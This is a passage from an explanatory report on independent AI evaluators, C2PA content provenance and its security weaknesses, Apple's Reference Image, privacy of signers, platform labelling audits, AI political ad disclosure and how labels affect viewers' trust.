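METR's embedded work appears to move towards Level 2, but Anthropic's control of redactions limits what outsiders can verify. The same proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also recommends standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

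### The developers' case for control

Developers have a reasonable security reason to limit access, since every outside organisation with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another target. METR reported that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

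This is a good argument for demanding strict security from evaluators. METR said in February 2026 that it already limits information about unreleased models to the staff directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. The argument is much weaker as a reason to let the developer edit an evaluator's conclusions, because most conclusions about risk would not help a thief.

The confidentiality argument is harder to assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends secrecy on the familiar grounds of misuse and competition, and gives details of computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Anthropic said its November redactions removed information that could speed up its competitors. Such secrecy may even improve safety if faster competition would make everyone less careful.

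*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that other companies could copy safety practices that work and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly. The two positions conflict most over details that are useful for both safety and competition. An outsider who has seen the hidden material could help settle such cases. For example, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and assessed whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction.

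Expert evaluators are scarce, and money can only partly solve that. METR reports commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, yet its embedded team at Anthropic has six people. The shortage is a reason to train more evaluators and start looking for them early, but it does not justify giving the available experts only a few days.

A four-week test can delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. But METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, so longer access is possible at least sometimes. Developers can also separate some assessments from launches. METR designed its 2026 pilot to examine whole companies periodically, which avoids delaying any particular product, though a more dangerous model could arrive between assessments.

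### Who decides what counts as harm

Even an independent expert may test for the wrong thing. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that organisers usually let the public test only systems that developers had already built. Participants could show that a model broke the rules but had little influence over its design.

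Singh and colleagues want affected people to help decide what counts as harm, starting early in development. They argue that everyday experiences of harm should shape what people can reasonably expect from a safe system. Brindle's graders, for example, might pass the swimwear picture because it isn't a nude. Women who have had their photographs altered this way might call it abuse, and Brindle would then need a different filter and a different test.

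Affected people won't always agree. Specialists still have to test how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, because a public panel would be a poor place to work that out. But affected people don't need a security clearance to judge whether an altered photograph humiliates its subject, and Brindle could ask them before writing its threat model. The interviews and observations show how developers and organisers leave people out of such decisions, though they don't measure how much including more people would reduce harm.

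## How C2PA records origin and where its guarantees fail

C2PA manifests use the same kind of cryptography as online banking, and security researchers have found little wrong with the cryptography itself. They have found faults in how the standard combines the pieces and in what the software that reads manifests doesn't check. These faults matter a great deal when someone offers a photograph as proof that an event happened, but little when an AI company honestly marks its own pictures.

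### How a camera signs a photograph

C2PA depends on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one pixel almost certainly gives a different one. A digital signature is made with a private key and shows that the key's holder approved some data. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

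A phone that supports C2PA signs a photograph in five steps:

1. The camera software writes assertions about the file, such as the phone's model and the description "Digital capture sampled from real life".
2. It computes a hash of the picture and records that too, which ties the manifest to this picture and no other.
3. It gathers the assertions into a single statement, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches a certificate.
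5. An outside timestamp service signs a record of the time.

A signature alone proves only that somebody held a key, so a certificate authority issues a certificate that connects the key to a particular product. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it has approved. Secure websites and signed PDFs use the same type of certificate (C2PA, 2025). Because certificates expire, the timestamp shows viewers that the phone signed while its certificate was current.

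A validator, the software that reads manifests, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. It then traces the certificate to an authority on the trust list and compares the certificate's dates with the timestamp. It can also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate (cancelled it early, perhaps because someone stole the key), but C2PA does not require this check.

C2PA now lets only hardware and software tools sign manifests, not people, according to IPTC (2026), the technical standards body for the news industry. A newspaper that wants its name on a picture adds a separate statement of identity, signed with its own certificate, which costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year.

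*Public content provenance for organizations*, by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its British counterpart, compares provenance to the work of a notary, who witnesses a signature and records the date. Just as a notary can witness someone signing a false statement, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, such as actors covered in fake blood.

### One picture from capture to upload

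Suppose a resident photographs a dry high street, crops out a parked car, has Brindle's model add floodwater, and posts the result. If the phone, the cropping app and Brindle all support C2PA, each tool adds a manifest that refers to the previous one.

| Stage | What the newest manifest records | What a viewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A phone camera captured the picture | The phone's software signed it as a camera capture |
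| Crop | The app cropped an earlier picture | The app reports a crop, and the phone's record is still attached |
| AI edit | Brindle's software edited the picture with generative AI | The picture began as a photograph and now contains AI-made changes |
| Upload | Nothing new, unless the network signs its own copy | The full history if the network keeps the manifest, otherwise nothing |

A cropping app that didn't support C2PA might delete the phone's manifest. If it left the manifest in place, the recorded hash would no longer match the picture, and a validator would report a problem even though the resident had only cropped out a car.

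OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for a service that checks files, distinguishes four states: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. If a manifest is trusted, a viewer can conclude that a product with an approved certificate signed the statements in it, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. If it is only valid, the signature matches but the certificate does not lead to an approved authority. The viewer then knows that somebody signed the file, but has little reason to believe that the manifest names the real signer.

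An invalid manifest means something no longer matches. IPTC notes that software can't tell whether the change was malicious or innocent, and OpenAI advises against treating such a manifest as reliable evidence. A missing manifest supports no conclusion on its own.

### Watermarks and missing signals

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in case they lose their C2PA manifests. By the end of July it was also watermarking audio.

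A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest. The tool stores a copy of the manifest in a database and hides an identifier in the picture, and a validator can use that identifier to look up the record. C2PA calls the watermark a soft binding and the hash a hard binding. A fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance can also be used to find the record, without changing any pixels.

Soft bindings are less certain than hashes. Detectors rely on statistics, so they can miss a real watermark or find one that isn't there. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with each record so a person can check that the record belongs to the picture. Most companies keep their watermarking methods secret, because publishing them would help people remove the marks, so C2PA validators have to query each registered company's system separately.

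A viewer can conclude little when neither signal is found. OpenAI warns that its checker can miss an OpenAI picture if the signals have degraded or an older model made it. The checker also looks only for OpenAI's signals, so it would report "not detected" for the flooded high street picture even if Brindle's record of the AI edit were intact.

The absence of a detectable AI signal is good evidence that a picture is real only if nearly all AI tools add marks and nearly all the marks survive. Suppose a journalist has 1,000 pictures, 200 of them made with AI, and a detector that never flags a real photograph. If the detector finds signals in 50 of the AI pictures, the other 150 remain among 950 pictures with no signal. A picture with no signal then has about a 16% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% before the check. If the detector instead finds signals in 180 of the AI pictures, the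 chance is about 2%.

IPTC hopes people will eventually treat a missing manifest as a warning sign. That would also cast suspicion on witnesses who have old phones or who removed the manifest for their own safety.

### Nikon's cancelled certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, which gave the image a valid Nikon signature with a false record of its origin.

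Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The available validators still accepted the pug image because they did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his pictures. Nikon could not change the default itself because other organisations write the validators.

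Revocation also hurt honest customers. Nikon told early users that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance, and this included genuine photographs.

### The 2026 security analysis

The Nikon case exposed a fault in one camera and a gap in how validators worked. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that the validator gap comes from the standard itself. Nine of the 11 authors are from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is from the US National Security Agency.

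Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the programme that certifies products. They also did the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers write a protocol as precise rules, assume an attacker can interfere with messages, and use software to explore how the protocol could then run. If the camera and the validator can end up with conflicting information about something important, the design has a flaw that careful programming alone won't fix.

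C2PA's two stated security goals are that validators can detect tampering with a manifest and with the protected parts of a file. The researchers added three they consider essential. The camera and validator should agree on the timestamp, different validators should reach the same verdict, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. In their summary paper, which extends the findings to versions 2.3 and 2.4, they conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals.

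That conclusion counts both promises C2PA broke and things it never promised as failures. C2PA deliberately leaves some parts of a file unprotected, so changing them doesn't break its promises. Failures to enforce revocation are more damaging. If a conforming validator accepts a certificate whose key is known to be compromised, whoever has the key can sign false statements, and even C2PA's two narrower guarantees fail.

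C2PA made revocation checks optional partly to protect privacy. Under the method it allows, a validator asks about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what a viewer is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer published lists of all revoked certificates, which a validator can download without revealing which certificate it is checking, but the specification forbids them.

C2PA says in its security guidance that validators can check manifests "indefinitely", even after the certificates behind them expire or an authority revokes them. An authority can also limit a revocation to signatures made after a certain date, so that pictures signed before a key was stolen keep their credentials. Keeping older records valid is sensible, but it depends on reliable dates, and the formal analysis showed that validators can accept a timestamp that isn't the original.

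Records also don't always last. A picture from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

The researchers also found validators that contradicted each other. In one test, an Adobe tool reported the signature on a Nikon picture as valid, while another conforming validator reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Some tools gave conflicting results about whether AI had made a picture.

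Location data was unreliable too. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in an unprotected part of the file so that people can remove it later. The researchers found that a validator would display a false location without warning. A newsroom should therefore not assume that the signature protects every detail a validator displays.

### Certification, fixes and C2PA's response

C2PA's conformance programme is supposed to show buyers which products follow the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relied largely on companies' own statements, did not examine how products worked or inspect their source code, and set no security requirements for validators. IPTC, which has been through the programme, describes it more favourably, as a way to vet products and ensure they produce and check records correctly.

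An outside test supports the researchers' doubts. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated picture that passed validation as a photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the programme's highest current security rating.

Neal Krawetz, one of the paper's lead authors, designed SEAL, a rival scheme for signing media, and may benefit if C2PA looks weak. This is a better reason to be cautious about the paper's recommendations than about its test results, because other people can repeat the validator tests, and Horshack, who isn't one of the authors, found the Nikon flaw.

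C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, released in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. The researchers say that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest thing is IPTC's July 2026 guide for news organisations, which says that recent versions of the standard have dealt with problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps in the signed content. This may well answer part of the criticism about timestamps, but not the criticism about revocation, which the guide doesn't mention.

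IPTC also points to reviews by NIST and by the intelligence agencies of five countries. The agencies' guidance, the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, dates from January 2025, more than a year before the security analysis. It encourages organisations to start preparing for Content Credentials but describes the field as "nascent and rapidly evolving". The guidance endorses the idea, but it is much weaker evidence that the protocol can withstand an attack.

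Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Their advice applies most strongly when a manifest is meant to prove that a photograph is real, because a forger would gain from faking that proof. It applies less to Brindle's manifests, which identify pictures as AI-made. Few people would want to forge that statement, so the main risk is that the manifest gets lost.

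### Apple's signature at the sensor

Apple's Reference Image, announced in September 2026, is meant to prevent failures like Nikon's by signing a picture before other software can alter it. It is available on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, as a mode the photographer has to select (Apple, 2026). iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports restrictions at launch in China and the EU.

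Each camera sensor generates its own private key in the factory. In the new mode, the sensor signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture, before the data reaches the phone's operating system. A separate security chip signs details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom. Apple calls the resulting bundle a digital negative.

Raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, so the photographer can have Apple's servers "develop" the negative. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. Apple says nobody, including its own staff, can see the picture while this happens. The photographer then has an ordinary photo she can edit and a reference image showing what the sensor captured.

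Apple also handles time differently. The phone collects a signed time from Apple about every 15 minutes on average, and requests another after the photograph. If the resident's phone had collected one at 14:05 and the next at 14:21, she could prove that she took the picture in those 16 minutes. If her phone had been offline for two days, the range would be at least two days.

Apple criticises systems based on C2PA for attaching records after capture and for depending on every tool in the editing chain. The Nikon case supports the criticism about capture. But C2PA covers video, audio, documents and the output of AI tools from many companies, while Apple's Reference Image covers still photographs from two phones. Reference Image also depends on Apple for the sensor's certificate, the processing and the final signature. It would not mark the picture of the flooded high street as AI-made, although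 the resident could use it to show that the street had been dry.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory has worked on such tools with the human rights group WITNESS for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He says it is still unclear how the method handles photographs of screens and existing pictures. A sensor can accurately record a fake picture on a monitor, and the signature would be genuine. Apple uses a private AI model to look for fraud in the sensor data and can revoke every image from a suspicious sensor, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether the model looks for photographed screens.

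Apple's paper describes what the company designed the system to do. Evidence for the design will be stronger once outsiders have attacked it as persistently as they have attacked C2PA.

### Privacy and the limits of anonymity

A record of where a picture came from can also reveal who took it. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* about a documentary film-maker whose distributors require her to use C2PA-enabled software. She gives her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the footage may carry a record that leads back to her, even though she used no AI. The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates the risk without measuring how often such exposure happens.

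C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of harms, quoted in World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, that use of its tools "may result in human rights violations". The standard lets people redact some details, such as location, but not every type of assertion, and the redacted information may still be accessible elsewhere. Some tools do not yet support redaction well.

IPTC therefore advises newsrooms to remove all C2PA data from a picture before publication and sign it again with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This protects the photographer, but readers lose the camera's original record and have to trust the newsroom's account. The protection depends on newsrooms following these steps properly. Taddist's *Privacy vulnerabilities in C2PA content provenance systems* finds that poor practices can expose the locations, identities and equipment of journalists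 in dangerous places.

Removing names and locations may not keep a photographer anonymous, because the signing certificate can link her photos. If she posts holiday photos under her own name and protest photos anonymously, a shared certificate would connect them. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares several ways to prevent this.

| Approach | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the certificate's issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with the current standard? |
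|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate for every picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly |

Google uses a new certificate for each picture on the Pixel 10. This would stop a viewer from connecting the holiday photos to the protest, but a government could still try to make the issuer reveal who received each certificate. Unlinkable signatures let the photographer prove a chosen fact, such as membership of a news agency, without revealing anything else about herself. A zero-knowledge proof lets her show that the picture was signed with an approved certificate without showing which one. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but current validators would need changes to read the proofs. Apple instead puts the same signature on every reference image, so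 viewers can't tell whether two came from the same phone.

IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, as saying that people can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. Paquin's prototypes suggest that this is too strong, since a photographer could prove that an approved camera signed her picture, or that she belongs to a trusted agency, without revealing which camera or which member. But Reinitz is right that viewers would lose something, because they couldn't look up an anonymous photographer's earlier work or ask her what happened outside the frame.

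Anonymity also makes stolen keys harder to deal with. Apple says it can revoke fraudulent reference images without exposing the photographer, but that relies on Apple running the whole system. Paquin's zero-knowledge proof shows that a certificate was valid when the photographer anonymised the picture. If Nikon discovered a week later that someone had stolen the key, people looking at the picture could not learn of the theft from the proof alone.

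## Whether provenance marks reach viewers

In a field test in March 2026, the two best-performing social networks labelled two thirds of the AI images and videos that a tester posted, while Instagram labelled one image in seven. Many of the unlabelled files carried a mark that the network did not read. Researchers found that labels were also often missing from posts by ordinary users and political campaigns.

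### Indicator's October 2025 audit

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in three weeks. Any post without an AI label was therefore a failure, whatever the cause.

The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram, regularly failed to label output from their own generators. Those failures are the hardest to excuse, because a company that runs both the generator and the platform doesn't need a shared standard to recognise its own output.

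Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. They declined to comment on the record, but told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and is a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and expected display to increase in the coming months.

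Parsons added that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users. An audit of visible labels measures what viewers can see, so it would miss this use. Internal use could still protect people if, for example, a network demoted a fake without telling anyone.

### Why a marked picture can go unlabelled

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

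Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was attaching C2PA data more consistently. It is hard to say how much the platforms themselves improved, because the two tests used different mixes of tools.

Whether a file got a label depended on the tool, the platform and the device used to upload it. OpenAI's files were labelled most often, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of them. IPTC (2026) attributed many of the other results to differences in where companies record that AI made a picture. OpenAI and Google put this information in a C2PA manifest but use different versions of the specification. Meta puts it in an ordinary metadata field called Digital Source Type. A platform therefore has to check the right place and be able to read the format used there.

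| Maker | Where it records AI origin | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler form | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently not read |
| Google | C2PA manifest, more complex form | Labelled | Missed | Apparently not read |
| Meta | IPTC metadata field | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed different companies' files. If Brindle had attached a manifest like Google's to its picture of the flooded high street, and the user had uploaded the same file to LinkedIn, Pinterest and Instagram, only LinkedIn would have labelled it.

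Mismatched fields can't explain all of Instagram's result. The 67% scores suggest that about a third of the test files came from each company. If the same was true of the 105 images on Instagram, about 35 were Meta's, and Instagram missed more than half of them even though it looks for the field that Meta uses.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. It maintains the vocabulary that all three companies use, so it has some interest in wider adoption, but the test results support its advice. Writing a second field also takes little work. But ordinary metadata has no signature, so anyone can add the field to a real photograph or delete it from a fake one.

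IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went further, saying the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That criticism is reasonable for Instagram but too strong for LinkedIn and Pinterest, which labelled most of the test files before any of these laws required it. Both audits predate the August 2026 marking rules and California's January 2027 platform duty, so they can't show how platforms behave under a legal duty.

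### Manifests lost after upload

According to the marketing company Make Influence, most major social networks remove C2PA metadata when they recompress an upload, even if they have just used it to add their own label. Someone who saves Brindle's picture from one network and posts it on another may therefore upload a file with no manifest. The second network could still detect Brindle's watermark if it checked for it.

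Make Influence also summarises *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a June 2026 analysis in which the think tank RAND argues that C2PA succeeds only if every tool from capture to display consistently follows the standard. RAND considers this unrealistic when most platforms recompress everything people upload. The objection is strongest for a photographer who wants her camera's record to follow a picture everywhere, and weaker for AI labels on a single network, because the network can read the manifest before recompressing the file.

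A June 2026 test also found problems at the upload stage. According to *Digital Provenance*, a report by the consultancy Rubinlake, a group called AI Identifiers tried nine major platforms and found that only three automatically accepted C2PA-signed files. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation procedures or older publishing systems that removed the metadata. Rubinlake doesn't name the platforms, so the result can't be compared with Indicator's, and a platform that accepts a signed file may still not show viewers a label.

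### How common manifests are

Most pictures on the web may have no manifest for a platform to lose. Metawatch, an IPTC project that checks the metadata of pictures collected from websites, had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives the share as 0.22%.

The sample is not random and seems to cover mainly news publishers, since the sites where Metawatch found manifests include The Kathmandu Post, The Astana Times and Livedoor News in Japan. IPTC does not explain how it chose the publishers. Four of the 15 pictures came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share would be about 0.16%.

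Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another no longer matched its picture, which typically happens when the service that delivers a website's images recompresses them. OpenAI had signed six of the pictures, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None had a camera maker's signature, although PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Leica and Nikon began adding support for C2PA in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. Photographers may not have used the feature, or newsroom software may have deleted the records before publication. Metawatch checks only the published file, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

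The share had been 0.09% in May. The rise since then is weak evidence of rapid growth, because the count went from four pictures to 15 while the sample grew by about half. A few new websites could account for the whole increase.

PetaPixel spent two weeks in 2025 using a browser extension that displays Content Credentials and found it mostly useless because so few companies had adopted them consistently. It singled out Samsung, whose Galaxy S25 phones attached a C2PA record only to pictures edited with AI. This helps to identify those pictures, but gives the owner of an unedited photograph nothing to prove that it is real.

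Supporters of the standard are more optimistic. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026) points to a growing list of certified products and an early shift from "supported" to "relied upon". Indicator notes that companies have already applied billions of machine-readable signals or labels to AI content. These claims are compatible with the tiny share Metawatch found, because most AI pictures never appear on a news site. But a list of certified products shows only what software can do, and readers benefit only when publishers use that software and leave the records in place.

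### Detection tools for the public

A viewer who sees no label can still check a picture with a detector from the company she suspects made it. Californian and EU rules on such tools took effect in August 2026. That month, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on a survey by Indicator and WITNESS of 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under the Californian law, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs.

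Only six of the 13 had a dedicated public detector. Indicator considered the other seven in apparent breach of their legal obligations. The count came very soon after the rules took effect, so some companies may have just been late. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that many large technology companies, including Meta and TikTok, introduced detectors in the months around the deadline.

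The companies' detectors were also unreliable. In 243 tests by Indicator and WITNESS, only one company's detector recognised all the images from that company's own generator. Even a perfect detector would help only viewers who were already suspicious and had some idea which company's detector to try. Someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to stop and upload a picture to a company's website.

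### Content that users post

Indicator's platform audits used files from companies that had promised to mark their output, so they don't measure how often platforms label files from tools that never add marks. If a network hosted 1,000 AI pictures, 600 of them from tools that add marks, and labeled two thirds of those 600 and no others, it would score 67% in a test like Indicator's, but only 40% of its AI pictures would have a label. A scammer could avoid automatic labels based on marks by choosing a tool that doesn't add them.

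To measure labelling of content already in circulation, researchers must identify which posts contain AI-generated material. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram search results for each of 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people independently judged each post from its images alone, without seeing its labels or hashtags. After some initial practice, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those by discussion.

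About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and around half of those had an AI label. On Instagram the team found only 13 AI posts, far too few for a reliable estimate, and three of them (23%) had a label. Some of the unlabelled Instagram posts may have followed the rules, because Meta required users to label realistic AI video and audio but not still images. The judges may also have missed the most convincing fakes, so the results apply to AI content that trained people can recognise.

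Stanusch and colleagues also checked where labels appeared. TikTok's official label was visible in the app and on the website, but creators could also disclose AI use with a hashtag, which viewers might not see unless they expanded the description. Instagram often put its label behind a second tap, and its website showed no label. Counting every label as a success would therefore overestimate how many viewers are likely to notice one.

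Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts for a larger study, the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*. On TikTok, creators had added most of the labels, and many videos that needed a label under TikTok's rules had none. YouTube labelled videos more often, including many that did not meet its own criteria. It put most labels in the expanded description, but displayed them more prominently on a small number of sensitive videos.

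The hashtags skew this sample towards creators who disclose, because many of them were openly advertising their use of AI. People who want to pass off an AI video as real would avoid such hashtags, and their labelling rate is probably lower.

YouTube's unnecessary labels also matter, because viewers have less reason to take any label seriously if a network labels too many ordinary videos. Indicator's audits could not measure unnecessary labeling, because every file it posted was AI-made.

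### Disclosure in political advertising

Most political campaigns that used AI in the 2026 US midterms did not disclose it, even though campaigns are easier to identify than anonymous users. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election ads, published three counts of those made or altered with AI.

| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
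|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 2026 (ads to 11 October) | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

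The fall from 48% to 27% could reflect a change in how the project found ads rather than a decline in campaigns' honesty. The project finds ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff, who watch for signs of AI. In May the staff had only just started, so the first count relied more on the other two methods. As they watched more ads, they were bound to find more without disclaimers.

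The project's method is more likely to miss subtle, undisclosed uses of AI than disclosed ones, so the project considers its totals an undercount. The true share of AI ads with a disclaimer is therefore probably below the October figure of 27%.

Many of the ads without disclaimers may have been legal. There is no federal requirement, and only 30 states require some sort of disclaimer for AI content in political ads. The ads in the October count ran in 34 states, so at least four of those had no such rule. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes many of the missing disclaimers to differences between state laws. But *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reported that state rules had not stopped ads from running without disclosure.

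The totals also combine different uses of AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes some ads that used AI in place of stock footage, such as a handshake. In an ad from Ken Paxton's Texas Senate campaign, an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue. A missing disclaimer matters much more in the second case, so the share of deceptive ads that carry a disclaimer would be more useful than the share of all AI ads that do.

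Social networks could solve only part of this problem by reading provenance marks better. Many political ads run on broadcast television, where viewers have no file to inspect and depend on the campaign to put a notice on the screen.

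## How labels and credentials change viewers' judgement

A detailed C2PA record makes people trust a news picture more, and an AI label usually makes them believe a picture or headline slightly less. Most measured effects are small. AI labels lower belief in true claims as well as false ones.

A label can separately affect where a viewer thinks an image came from, whether she believes what it shows, and what she does with it. Suppose she sees Brindle's picture of the flooded high street with the notice "AI-generated". If she had taken it for a photograph, the label corrects her belief about its origin. The street may still have flooded, since a local newspaper could have used an AI picture to illustrate a real event. Even if she doesn't believe there was a flood, she might share the picture as a joke.

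### C2PA records on news pictures

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested C2PA records on 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway. Each person saw six news article previews, three from a widely trusted outlet such as BBC News and three from a less trusted one such as The Sun. The previews came in four versions, which the researchers assigned at random: no record, the Content Credentials logo alone, a panel with the picture's source, date and location, and a fuller panel that also covered verification and edits.

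The table gives the increase in average ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with previews that had no record.

| Record shown | Clarity about the picture's origin and content | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source, date and location | 1.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full panel | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The full panel had a respectable effect on trust, but the logo had little effect, and none in the US. Yet news organisations that piloted C2PA have preferred smaller, less detailed labels to reduce clutter. Trattner and colleagues also displayed the panels prominently, and say this probably made the panels more effective than they would be on a real news site.

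Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the records than trusted ones did. This helps an honest newspaper with a poor reputation, but it could also help a dishonest one that attaches a genuine record to a photograph and prints a misleading story underneath. Every picture in the experiment was authentic, so it can't show whether records help people tell real pictures from fakes.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that did include deceptive pictures. In it, 595 people in the US and UK rated nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with C2PA records attached. The records helped people spot deceptive composites, which combined material from several images. Trust in these composites fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and belief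 in the accompanying claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9.

Trust in honest items also fell, by 0.53 points when their record was marked "incomplete" and by 1.14 when it was marked "invalid". Feng and colleagues deliberately left these terms unexplained, because people on a real network would probably get no explanation either. They concluded that participants confused the record's credibility with the picture's. Recompression can invalidate a genuine manifest, so an honest publisher could lose readers' trust through a technical fault.

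The experiment had no control group that rated the feed twice without records, so some of the before-and-after changes could come from seeing the pictures a second time. Comparing participants who saw different records avoids this problem. For one genuine news article, trust fell by 0.48 points more among people who saw an "incomplete" record than among people who saw a normal one. This result covers only one article, but hostility towards C2PA is unlikely to explain it, since the research team included staff from Adobe and the BBC, two of C2PA's founders.

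### The wording of AI labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023, with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had judged misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of several.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.34 to about the 37th.

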